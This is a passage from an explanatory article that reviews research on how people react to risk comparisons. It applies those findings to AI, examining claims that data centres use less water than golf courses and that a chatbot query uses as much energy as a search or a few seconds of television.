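A person can consistently accept the risk of driving and oppose the plant's emissions. A driver takes a risk to get somewhere she wants to go, and she can slow down or stay at home. The plant's neighbours bear a risk so that a company can make its product, and most of them can escape it only by moving house. They bear this risk in addition to the risk of driving. If the figures are correct, though, driving is still more dangerous, and a resident who had assumed the opposite can learn this from the comparison.

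The authors thought some unrelated comparisons were worse than others. Telling parents that the emissions are safer than the peanut butter they give their children, which can contain aflatoxin, a poison from mould, would be at least as bad as mentioning seatbelts. People know that driving without a seatbelt is dangerous, but they don't think of peanut butter that way, so they would find the manager patronising and hard to believe. According to Fischhoff, the manual's tables of ready-made comparisons came with repeated warnings, in capital letters, that using them could severely damage the reader's credibility.

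A highly ranked comparison can still give people very little information. For example, residents who hear that a risk has fallen by 40 percent don't know whether it was large to begin with.

### Tests of the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people to rate the manual's examples of the 14 kinds of comparison. Participants imagined that a friend managed a factory in another town and wanted advice on how to explain its risks to residents. Their ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking. Comparisons of unrelated risks, which the manual ranked last, did fairly well.

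Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with their colleague Nancy Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They called the result surprising and admitted that critics of unrelated comparisons might have been too harsh, but they doubted that the result would hold in a town where people were angry. They also noted that the manual's example of an unrelated comparison was unusually modest, since the manager in it explained that he only wanted to put the risk in context. Real managers who use such comparisons often go further and claim that the risk is acceptable.

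Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environment department, tested both explanations in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). Johnson gave the 14 comparisons to over 200 New Jersey residents. Some read about the friend in the other town, and others read about a dispute over a factory in their own town, run by a manager they didn't know. Neither group's ratings matched the manual's ranking. The ratings also didn't match it among people who said that the story made them angry, that they lived near industry or that they often worried about pollution. More than half of all ratings were positive. People disagreed so much that Johnson doubted whether any single ranking could describe the public.

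These results are evidence against the ranking, but a weak version of it could still be true. With only 14 items, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. Reading about an angry town is also a much milder experience than living in one.

For his next experiment, reported in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) recruited 303 residents and ended some of the manager's comparisons with the claim that was supposed to cause offence: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The claim didn't lower the ratings. Perhaps it was redundant, because people who hadn't seen it were just as likely to think the manager wanted them to accept the risk.

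The same experiment suggests that people can like a comparison without changing their view of the risk. Participants rated every comparison positively on average, but reading them did not significantly reduce their estimates of the factory's risk. It did raise their estimates of the factory's benefits, even though the comparisons were entirely about risk. One psychological theory had predicted this, because it holds that hearing a risk is low makes people feel better about the whole enterprise.

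The manual's claims found more support in conversation than in written tests. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), a summary of Johnson's New Jersey research, describes two focus groups with 22 people in all. Without prompting, participants complained about comparisons between industrial risks and smoking or driving. People may mind such a comparison more when someone makes it in person, but Johnson had only anecdotes to support that idea.

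The focus groups did want comparisons that would help with their own decisions, such as whether to drink tap or bottled water. So Johnson sent customers of two water companies a mock report on their water quality, with or without comparisons. Customers had a higher opinion of their water if they saw how it compared with other companies' water, but not if they saw how it compared with bottled water. Neither comparison made people less worried about safety or changed how much bottled water they planned to drink.

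Official standards, which the manual placed in the top rank, also had little effect. Johnson and a colleague told people living near factories that an industrial chemical had reached a source of their drinking water. The amount was just above or just below the legal standard, and treatment brought it either just under the standard or down to half of it. People were very concerned in every case, to about the same degree. Around half doubted that the government would set such limits properly, which may explain why meeting the standard did not reassure them.

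### The asbestos jury

In all these studies, people judged a comparison that nobody disputed. In their reply to Roth, Slovic and colleagues also reported an experiment in which someone disputed the comparison. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors. The jurors had to decide whether a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a junior high school had exposed students and staff to an unreasonable risk. All the jurors learned that three years at the school would cause an estimated 0.23 extra deaths per million students over their lifetimes.

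One group received only this information. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people:

- 88,000 deaths from smoking a pack a day for 20 years
- 170 from drinking a diet soft drink with saccharin every day for life
- 41 from chest X-rays
- 11 from eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day
- 4 from living in a brick house, because of radiation

An expert for the company explained the table and said he would have no concern about sending his own family to the school. The third group read all of this and then a reply from an expert for the school, who said the average reading could miss much higher levels during repairs. The school's expert mainly argued that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable. The expert said that even a tiny risk is too much if it brings no benefit or if a safer material would do the same job, and that the children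 had no choice about the risk.

Jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict:

| What the jurors read | Number of jurors | Average perceived risk | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate, the comparisons and the company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that, and the school's expert | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons lowered perceived risk by about a point and the share of guilty verdicts by almost half. The reply eliminated both effects.

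When jurors in the first group later saw the table too, 21 of the 30 lowered their rating of the risk and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Most seem to have accepted that the risk was smaller than they had thought without deciding that the company was therefore innocent.

The design leaves some doubt about what caused the changes. The second group saw the comparisons together with a confident expert who vouched for the school, and he might have swayed some of them even without the table. The school's expert attacked both the asbestos figure and the logic of the comparison, so jurors who raised their ratings may have decided that the risk was unacceptable, or only that 0.23 was too low. The verdicts also depend on few people, since 30 percent of 27 jurors is about eight.

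The school's expert also failed to point out that the table compares three years at the school with a lifetime of diet drinks, which makes the drinks look about 740 times as dangerous. If a lifetime is 70 years, a year of diet drinks is only about 32 times as dangerous as a year at the school. The difference is still large, but much of the original gap came from comparing periods of different lengths.

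Slovic and colleagues found it remarkable that one short critique could cancel the effect of comparisons that made the asbestos risk look tiny. They doubted that experts who favour leaving asbestos in schools would persuade the public in a dispute, however good their numbers were. They also warned that the trial was artificial and the arguments were brief.

When Johnson repeated the trial with older jurors in New Jersey, the comparisons and the criticism moved people in the same directions as before, but by less. He also added a version in which the company's expert raised the likely criticisms himself and argued that they were wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. The later criticism then had a weaker effect or none. Criticism therefore weakens a comparison less than the first trial suggested, at least when the person making the comparison answers the criticism in advance.

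Existing beliefs mattered more than the format of the comparisons. In Johnson's (2004) *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, 309 residents judged the same asbestos case after reading comparisons in different formats. Some saw only deaths, others saw several measures of harm, and some read an explanation that justified the comparison. Johnson combined their answers about the risk, the company's liability and what to do about the asbestos into a single score. Concern about asbestos and beliefs about carcinogens, such as the belief that any exposure leads to cancer, explained 33 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the comparison format, age, income and other personal details raised that only to 36 percent.

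That contrast probably overstates the case against comparisons. Concern about asbestos is very close to what the score measures, so it was bound to predict the score well. Still, a risk comparison with peanut butter will do little to reassure a reader who believes that a single asbestos fibre can kill.

### Outrage and risk charts

Sandman uses "outrage" to mean people's response to features of a risk other than its size. In his 1993 checklist for communicators, *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, he asks whether the comparison risk provokes less outrage than the risk under discussion, for example because it is natural, voluntary or familiar. He also asks whether communicators would find the comparison useful or irritating if it were about a risk that worried them.

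In June 1993 researchers tested how outrage and explanations each affect people's sense of danger. They sent invented news stories about radiation in homes to homeowners in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 replied. In one story the radiation was natural radon, at a level expected to cause 40 lung cancers per 1,000 people over a lifetime. In another, the risk was 1 in 100,000, but someone had illegally made the foundations with radioactive sand from a nuclear storage site, and residents distrusted the official in charge.

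The radon was 4,000 times as dangerous as the nuclear waste, but homeowners who saw only the risk figures rated the radon 13.9 and the waste 12.6 on a threat scale from 4 to 23. That difference could have been due to chance. Reducing the waste risk by a further factor of ten made no significant difference either.

Comparisons were much better at conveying the actual difference in risk. Instead of cancer figures, some homeowners read how the radiation compared with normal outdoor levels. Those told that the waste added 1/200 of the normal level rated its danger at 10.9 on average, and those told that the radon was 20 times the normal level rated it at 16.5. A chart worked about as well, with average ratings of 10.4 for the waste and 15.8 for the radon. It showed the homeowner's own level on a ladder of radiation levels, along with the cancer risk at each level, some other causes of death,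 and the level at which the government recommends action.

Outrage also raised the ratings, with or without the chart. In a third story the risk was again 1 in 100,000, but the builders had used sand that turned out to contain natural uranium, and there was no distrusted official. Homeowners rated this threat at 9.8 without the chart and 7.6 with it, both almost three points below the ratings for nuclear waste.

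These comparisons had two advantages over the asbestos table. They compared radiation only with radiation, and the measurements in every story came from an independent scientist whom most readers trusted. The chart also combined several kinds of information, so nobody can tell which part produced the effect. Earlier research on radon had found almost no difference between explanations with various risk comparisons and explanations with none. Comparisons with normal levels can also mislead, because a small addition may be worth avoiding if the normal level of a substance is already harmful, while many times the normal level of another substance may do no harm.

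### How far the results apply

Almost all of this evidence comes from Americans who read a short text about an imaginary hazard and immediately answered questions. Many of Johnson's participants were volunteers from parent-teacher associations and Scout groups. Apart from the 2013 replication, the experiments date from 1978 to 2004, and they involved hazards such as asbestos, radon and factory emissions. People who argue about a real hazard for months hear many comparisons and replies, and have something to lose.

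The best-supported conclusion is that people judge a risk by more than the number of deaths. Studies have found this in different decades, with different samples and several ways of asking. The evidence that a comparison can make a risk seem smaller is more mixed. Comparisons did so in the asbestos trials and the radiation study but not in Johnson's factory experiment, so it is risky to predict the effect of a new comparison without testing it. The evidence on which comparisons people prefer is the weakest. Tests did not support the one detailed ranking, and no other has replaced it.

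Applying these findings to AI takes some guesswork. AI is new, and many people feel they never agreed to it, so the 1978 study gives some reason to expect that comparisons with familiar, voluntary activities won't satisfy them. The experiments on the manual's ranking make this less certain, because people who might have been expected to resent such comparisons often rated them as useful.

Johnson found that people cared far more about efforts to reduce a risk than about its size, and responded especially well to a promise to keep reducing it. He suggested that such a promise, if sincere, might do more for public trust than comparisons alone, even when the risk is already below the official limit.

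## Data-centre water compared with golf courses

In November 2022 Google published its data centres' water figures, which it had previously fought to keep private. Google's *Our commitment to climate-conscious data center cooling* put the 2021 total at 4.3 billion gallons (about 16 billion litres) and compared it to the yearly needs of 29 golf courses in the American Southwest. Ben Townsend of Google explained the comparison in Data Center Frontier's *Google Developing New Climate-Conscious Cooling Tech to Save Water*: "Without context, it can be a scary number to the average consumer."

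Google's comparison depends on which golf courses it picked. It implies that each course uses 148 million gallons a year, which is high because southwestern courses have to keep grass green in or near a desert. The average American golf facility uses about 38 million gallons a year, so Google could just as accurately have said 113 golf facilities. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts the company's water consumption in 2025 at 10.9 billion gallons. That equals 74 courses at the rate Google used, or 286 average facilities. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, got 40 by using courses in California's Coachella Valley. By November 2026 Google was also using lawns as a baseline, saying that Americans put over 100 times as much water on them as all US data centres use.

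Others in the industry have compared AI's water use with that of golf courses. In November 2025 the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote in a Fox News op-ed that AI's water use was "less than America's golf courses", as WIRED reported. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build a huge data centre near the Great Salt Lake in Utah, made the same argument in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Kevin O'Leary says data centres use less water than golf courses*. The USGA, which governs golf in the United States, uses a larger baseline for its own sport, telling course managers that golf takes only about 1.3 percent of the country's irrigation water.

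### Masley's argument

The most thorough version comes from Andy Masley, who runs an organisation in Washington, DC, that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He told WIRED that he was "just some guy" interested in how the media covered the subject. Masley thinks people mistakenly compare a data centre's water use with their own, when they should compare it with that of other industries.

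Masley estimates that US data centres consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, including the water that power plants used to generate their electricity. That was about 0.2 percent of the roughly 132 billion gallons the United States consumes each day. The data centres themselves used about 50 million gallons a day, which is 0.04 percent of the national total and 3 percent of what golf courses use. Most of that water supported internet services other than AI. AI accounted for about a fifth of data centres' electricity, so Masley assigns it a fifth of the on-site water, or 10.6 million gallons a day. That is eight times what the water utility supplies in his home town of 16,000 people. He thinks Americans should worry about AI's water use as much as they would about the country adding eight more such towns.

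Masley also compares AI's water use with personal water footprints. The average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons of fresh water a day, less than 8 percent of it at home. Most of it goes into food, and a single burger takes over 400 gallons to produce. The water AI used on site in 2023 matched the footprints of about 25,000 people. Masley expects that use to grow tenfold by 2030, to the equivalent of 250,000 people's footprints, or 4 percent of the population growth he expects over five years. Someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot is therefore worrying about a very small part of her water use.

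Masley thinks a data centre is, locally, like any other factory. He found only one place where data centres seemed to have contributed to higher water costs, Newton County, Georgia. There, he says, a Meta data centre uses about 2 percent of the county's water, and the county expects a pharmaceutical plant to use 1.5 to 4 percent. Masley points out that sediment from construction caused the dry taps near the Meta site that were the subject of a famous New York Times story. He also argues that data centres pay far more tax per gallon of water than most industries, so a dry town that needs revenue should prefer them.

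His total for data centres nationwide looks too low, however. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) estimates that data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023 and nearly 800 billion more through power plants. Together that is about 627 million gallons a day, or 0.5 percent of Masley's figure for the whole country. His total also conflicts with his statement that generating a kilowatt-hour takes 4.35 litres of water. At that rate, the 176 billion kilowatt-hours data centres used in 2023 would take about 550 million gallons a day for electricity alone. The correction more than doubles his percentage, though the share is still small.

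### How far golf is ahead

The laboratory's estimates convert to 17.4 billion gallons a year on site and about 211 billion through power plants.

*Golf courses reduce water usage by 31 percent according to national survey* (Hartmann, 2025) reports that golf courses used 1.63 million acre-feet of water in 2024, or 531 billion gallons at 325,851 gallons per acre-foot. The 31 percent fall is measured from 2005, which implies about 770 billion gallons in that year. The press often uses a figure of 2.08 billion gallons a day, or 759 billion a year, which would have been about right in 2005 but is higher than the 2024 total.

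Golf's lead depends on which of these numbers someone chooses:

| Data-centre water in 2023 | Golf in 2024 (531 billion gallons) | Golf at the press figure (759 billion gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| On site only (17.4 billion gallons) | 30 times as much | 44 times as much |
| On site and at power plants (229 billion gallons) | 2.3 times as much | 3.3 times as much |

The right-hand column is out of date, which leaves a choice between 30 and 2.3. The golf estimate is also uncertain. According to GCM's *From acre-feet to outcomes*, only 12.6 percent of the 13,952 facilities that received the industry's survey completed it, and the analysts extrapolated from those with water meters. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the comparison as much as the choice of row does.

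The rows differ in which water uses they count. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the Berkeley report, told WIRED he is increasingly convinced that a data centre's water footprint should leave out power plants, because people don't usually count that water for other industries. The golf survey doesn't count it either, so the top row treats both sides alike. However, most of a data centre's water use happens at power plants. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites studies that put this indirect use at 2.4 to 12 times direct use. Golf's pumps and mowers also use electricity, but presumably only a tiny fraction of what data centres use. If an analyst counted power-plant water on both sides, golf's lead would probably stay close to 2.3.

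Power-plant water is also harder to estimate. The laboratory assumed that every data centre uses the average mix of power plants in its region, so it ignored private contracts for wind or solar power and on-site generators. It also counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs as water use. Most of that evaporation would continue if the data centres closed, so closing them would save less than 211 billion gallons.

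The Next Web reached another ratio, 4.6, by dividing golf's 2.08 billion gallons a day by the 449 million gallons a day it said data centres use "for cooling". The 449 million seems to date from 2014. Mytton's *How much water do data centers use?* cites an earlier estimate from the Berkeley laboratory that US data centres used 626 billion litres that year, which is about 1.7 billion litres, or 449 million gallons, a day. About four-fifths of that was water for generating electricity, based on 2003 data about power plants. The laboratory's newer estimate of on-site use in 2023 is about 48 million gallons a day, so describing the 449 million as cooling water overstates cooling about ninefold. The ratio of 4.6 therefore compares golf in about 2005 with data centres in 2014, and includes power-plant water only for the data centres.

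### Withdrawal and consumption

Another choice is whether to count withdrawal, the water a user takes from a source, or consumption, the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. In 2021 Google withdrew 6.3 billion gallons and discharged 1.7 billion, according to Trellis, so it consumed 4.6 billion, most of it at data centres.

Most users of a public water system return nearly all their water through the drains. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that data centres evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other users. If data centres use as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024, they could account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from US public water systems in 2030, but 4 to 7 percent of consumption, meaning water that is not returned.

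The survey's golf figure counts water applied to the grass, some of which soaks back into the ground, while the Berkeley report's data-centre figure counts only water consumed. Golf's water use therefore exceeds that of data centres by somewhat less than the table suggests, though nobody seems to know how much less.

### Growth

A comparison with golf also goes out of date quickly. US data centres' on-site water consumption tripled between 2014 and 2023, while golf's use fell, partly because courses closed. Google's consumption rose by 34 percent in 2025.

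Whether data centres will use more water than golf courses depends mostly on the power plants that supply their electricity. In the Berkeley laboratory's updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect data centres' electricity use to rise from 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 to 464 billion in 2028. At the laboratory's 2023 rate of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the 2028 amount would consume about 554 billion gallons of water, slightly more than golf uses now. The figure could be much lower if the new supply comes from wind and solar, which need very little water. Han and colleagues project that data centres will use 60 to 110 billion gallons on site in 2030, so golf would still use five to nine times as much if its use stayed level.

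### The error in *Empire of AI*

Mistakes can also make AI's water use look too large. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could need "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed by the entire population" of the town. The figure was about 1,000 times too high because of a misunderstanding about units. Confusing litres with cubic metres would produce an error of this size, since a cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

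Masley, who had been checking popular claims about AI and water, told Hao about the problem. In a public thread in late 2025, Hao acknowledged a substantial error, thanked him, and said she would work with her publisher to correct it.

A comparison with golf courses could have revealed the mistake. A town of 30,000 people who each use 50 gallons a day would use 1.5 million gallons a day. A thousand times that is 1.5 billion gallons a day, about as much as all the golf courses in the United States use combined. No single building uses anything close to that. Among the 65 data centres that Cooley and Shimabuku studied, the highest withdrawal was 3.9 million gallons a day.

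Smaller unit errors are easier to miss. Tom's Hardware's *Explosive AI buildout brings into question water supply concerns* reports that US data centres consumed over 60 billion gallons of water for cooling. This figure appears to be the Berkeley laboratory's 66 billion litres with the wrong unit, which would make it almost four times too high.

WIRED noted that even by the corrected figure, the data centre in Chile would have requested more water than all the town's residents consumed, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years. Google halted the project in 2024 after a court told it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

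### What a town can supply

The same amount of water can look very different when the baseline is local. In 2021 Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used 274.5 million gallons. By Google's comparison, that is less than two golf courses in the southwestern US use. It was also over a quarter of the city's water and almost triple the amount five years earlier, according to TechRadar's *Google's data center water usage is revealed*. The city spent months in a legal fight with The Oregonian newspaper to keep the figure from residents, arguing that it was a trade secret, before giving in.

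A quarter of a city's water is a lot for one company to use, but residents may still have enough. Masley says data centres use a higher share of local water in The Dalles than anywhere else, but have not harmed residents' access to water. To judge that claim, a resident would need to know how much water the city can supply and how close demand comes to that limit in a dry summer.

Shaolei Ren, a co-author of *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, thinks the main problem is peak demand, which yearly totals don't show. A utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year, when many data centres need the most cooling. A user's peaking factor is its highest daily demand divided by its average daily demand. Han and colleagues find that data centres often have a peaking factor of 6 and sometimes more than 10, while Cooley and Shimabuku give 1.5 to 2 as typical for hospitals. A data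 centre that averages 121,000 gallons a day, the median in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, would need 1.2 million gallons on its peak day if its peaking factor were 10.

Masley's 2 percent figure for Newton County compares the water used by Meta's existing data centre with the county's total use. When another data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, the relevant baseline was the county's spare supply, all of which the new centre could have used. "We just don't have the water," said a representative of the county's water authority. Both comparisons are fair, but the authority needs the second to decide whether it can approve the request.

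Han and colleagues estimate that data centres across the country could require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry cut its water use per unit of computing by 10 percent a year, the range would fall to 227 to 604 million. These figures are for the capacity utilities would need on peak days, so multiplying them by 365 would greatly overstate yearly use.

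Two Wisconsin data centres show how much water demand can vary between sites. Momentum West's promotional flyer, *Large Data Center Development Fact Sheet*, claims that a golf course in the state can use more water in a week than large data centres use in a year. Its example is a Microsoft site that uses 8,000 gallons a day, or 2.9 million a year, which a heavily watered course could use in a hot week. But Han and colleagues describe another data centre whose developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day, reportedly for cooling at first and later for fire suppression. The town had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, and the developer had to pay over $100 million for upgrades.

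The industry's other favourite baseline, the office building, has a similar weakness. Industry representatives cite a Virginia study to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91 percent of their 65 facilities withdrew more than the average large office, and that the median withdrew 6.7 times as much. Their sample consists of sites run by major technology companies, and these sites are probably larger than most data centres. Both findings could be right, but the second is more relevant to a town that expects one of those large sites.

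The source of the water matters too. About 76 percent of the water that Cooley and Shimabuku's facilities withdrew was fit to drink. Golf courses mostly use other sources. In 2024 wells supplied about 31 percent of their water, and lakes, ponds and streams about 26 percent. Recycled water made up 21 percent in 2020, according to the Asian Golf Industry Federation (2022). A course that irrigates from its own pond uses none of the town's treatment capacity, but one with a well may still be depleting the aquifer that the town depends on.

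Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. A data centre can avoid adding to this stress by cooling with air, but it then needs more electricity. At one company's planned sites in Louisiana, cooling by evaporation would cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent when the grid is under the most strain.

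### Where golf uses more

Defenders of data centres also have local examples. Masley's best one is Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Golf courses there use 29 billion gallons a year, about 3.8 percent of the county's water. An outside estimate for all of Arizona's data centres in 2025 was 905 million gallons, which would be 0.12 percent of the county's water even if they were all in Maricopa. Masley calculates that the data centres bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon as the golf courses.

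This argument is much stronger than the national one because the courses and the data centres are in the same desert. If the county has to cut back on water, it makes sense to consider golf first. The argument would be stronger still if it included the source of the water used by the courses and the data centres, since southwestern golf is one of the main users of recycled water, and closing a course that uses it wouldn't directly add to the drinking supply.

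Masley also imagines Arizona replacing all its golf courses with data centres that use the same total amount of water. He says this would raise an extra $42 billion a year in tax, more than the state's entire tax revenue in 2023. But the estimate assumes the average tax per gallon would hold for about 30 times as many data centres, and there may not be enough demand, land or electricity for them.

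He has a better reply on cost. Most water utilities charge homes and businesses separately, so a new industrial customer doesn't automatically raise household bills. Han and colleagues add that state laws often require large users to pay their share of new infrastructure, and that one company has committed up to $400 million to public water systems in Louisiana. But paying for new supply doesn't make it available quickly. An Indiana project to supply a district that includes a large data centre should take about six years, and finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

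The Next Web calls O'Leary's comparison "a deflection dressed as a statistic", a charge close to whataboutism. That is too harsh as a criticism of the national comparison, which can correct the belief that data centres are a leading cause of America's water shortages. They aren't, at least so far. But O'Leary's project is in Utah, and how much water Florida's golf courses use has no bearing on whether the Great Salt Lake can spare any.

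A golf course's water use would matter to a local decision about a new data centre if the data centre led the course to use less. Willison suggested, not very seriously, that technology companies should buy country clubs in the Coachella Valley and turn them into public parks. If a company did that and built its data centre in the same valley, residents could subtract the water saved from the water the data centre needed. They would still have to check that both came from the same source, and that the savings came in the same hot weeks as the data centre's demand.

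## One chatbot query compared with a web search, an appliance and a human worker

The best-known comparison for AI's electricity use is that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* repeats it in a picture caption. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave either this ratio or the figure behind it, 3 watt-hours per query (enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for 18 minutes). Only five urged caution about such numbers.

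### Ten times a Google search

The energy figure for a web search dates from January 2009. Critics had said that a search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle, and Google (2009) replied that it used 0.3 watt-hours, about what a human body burns in ten seconds. According to ZME Science, Google hasn't published a figure since.

The energy estimate for a chatbot query started as a remark about money. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said in an interview that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Japan Times (2023) reported the remark in an article about how expensive chatbots were to run. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by Hennessy's ten to get 3 watt-hours per chatbot query. That result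 is not evidence that a chatbot query uses ten times as much energy as a search, because the calculation assumed that ratio.

The ratio of two costs matches the ratio of energy used only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. For chatbots in 2023, that share was small. De Vries reports an estimate that adding a chatbot to every Google search would require $100 billion of servers, or about $33 billion a year over three years. The servers would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $3 billion at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

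De Vries also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT's servers needed 564 megawatt-hours a day to answer 195 million requests, or at most 2.9 watt-hours each. The close match made the figure of 3 watt-hours look reliable. But Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that SemiAnalysis assumed very long exchanges, with answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 1,500 words. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, newer chips and servers that run below full power, and estimated 0.3 watt-hours per request.

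That is the same as Google's 2009 figure for a search, so a chatbot query now seems to use about as much energy as a search, down from ten times as much. The new ratio isn't reliable either, because it compares a 2025 chatbot with a 2009 search engine. Computers have become far more efficient since then, but Luccioni and colleagues note that search engines now use the same family of AI models as chatbots, and Google often puts an AI-written answer above its results. Nobody outside Google knows how much energy a search uses today.

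### What a query uses now

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain how he got the number. Two months later, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. Its figure came from measurements of Google's own machines and included the AI chips, the rest of each server, machines on standby, and overheads such as cooling. A narrower method that counts only busy AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours.

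Estimates of the energy used by an ordinary chatbot query now agree fairly well. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use and adjusted them to a common system boundary. The five estimates for a standard chatbot answer range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. Two of the five come from Google and OpenAI.

Other tasks use much more energy. The table gives Bahi's central estimates, and its last column converts them to television time at Google's rate of about nine seconds per 0.24 watt-hours.

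| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Television time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 13 seconds |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 45 seconds |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 minutes |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 3 minutes |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 hour 34 minutes |
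| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 22 hours |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent works through a task in many steps, calling the model at each one.

The evidence for reasoning and agents is much weaker than for chat. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured models with extended thinking switched on and off. Thinking increased the number of tokens per problem by only 21 to 75 percent and barely changed the energy per token. Much of the fourteenfold gap between a short answer and a reasoning answer may therefore come from longer questions and different models rather than from the thinking itself.

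The agent figures are based on two people's logs of their own work and on assumptions about energy per token, which varies greatly with how busy the machine is. In one set of tests in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, an agent that worked one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server fully loaded with requests. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours per attempt and fails half the time would use 300 watt-hours per successful task.

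The figure for a chat message also depends on whether it includes the energy used to develop the model. In Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of that energy. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 0.3 watt-hours left out development energy because the company has already trained the model and one more query doesn't add to the energy used in training. The earlier estimate is therefore closer to the marginal effect of a message, while the newer one is closer to the average effect.

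### Seconds of television

Elsworth and colleagues wrote that a median prompt uses less energy than nine seconds of television. Altman compared his figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query with running an oven for a little over one second or an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes. Both comparisons describe the same amount of energy, but the light bulb runs about a hundred times as long because an oven draws much more power. Almost any small amount of energy would run an oven only for a moment.

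Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009) said that raw numbers didn't put searches into perspective, which is an innocent reason for companies to use everyday comparisons. It calculated that a glass of orange juice caused as much carbon dioxide as 1,050 searches, and a cheeseburger as much as 15,000.

The comparisons also suit the companies. Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that per-query figures draw attention away from a company's total energy use and towards its customers' habits. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Joshi points out that Google's total energy use has been rising, and that the rate of growth doubled between 2023 and 2024. Both can be true if Google runs many more prompts, runs more energy-intensive ones, or uses more electricity for something else, such as training.

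A median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small number of prompts use disproportionate energy and pull the mean away from typical use. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but it can't be used to calculate total energy use. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each and 10 harder ones at 4.7. Multiplying the median, 0.24, by 100 gives 24 watt-hours, but the chatbot used about 69. Joshi says Google could easily have published the mean and range too, and he is right that readers would have learned more.

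Google's figure also covers only text, not images or video, and excludes model training, the user's own device and networks outside Google's control.

### Streaming, counted twice

TechRadar's *Is the outrage over AI energy use overblown?* compared Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt with streaming video. One prompt uses less electricity than 10 seconds of streaming to a 55-inch television, a comparison that makes the prompt's energy use look tiny.

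But the television uses nearly all of that electricity. By TechRadar's figures, the data centre that sends the video accounts for only 0.03 percent. If ten seconds of streaming match a prompt with the television included, then it takes about 33,000 seconds to match it with data centres alone, which is roughly nine hours. (Since TechRadar rounded the 0.03 percent, the answer could be anything from eight to eleven.)

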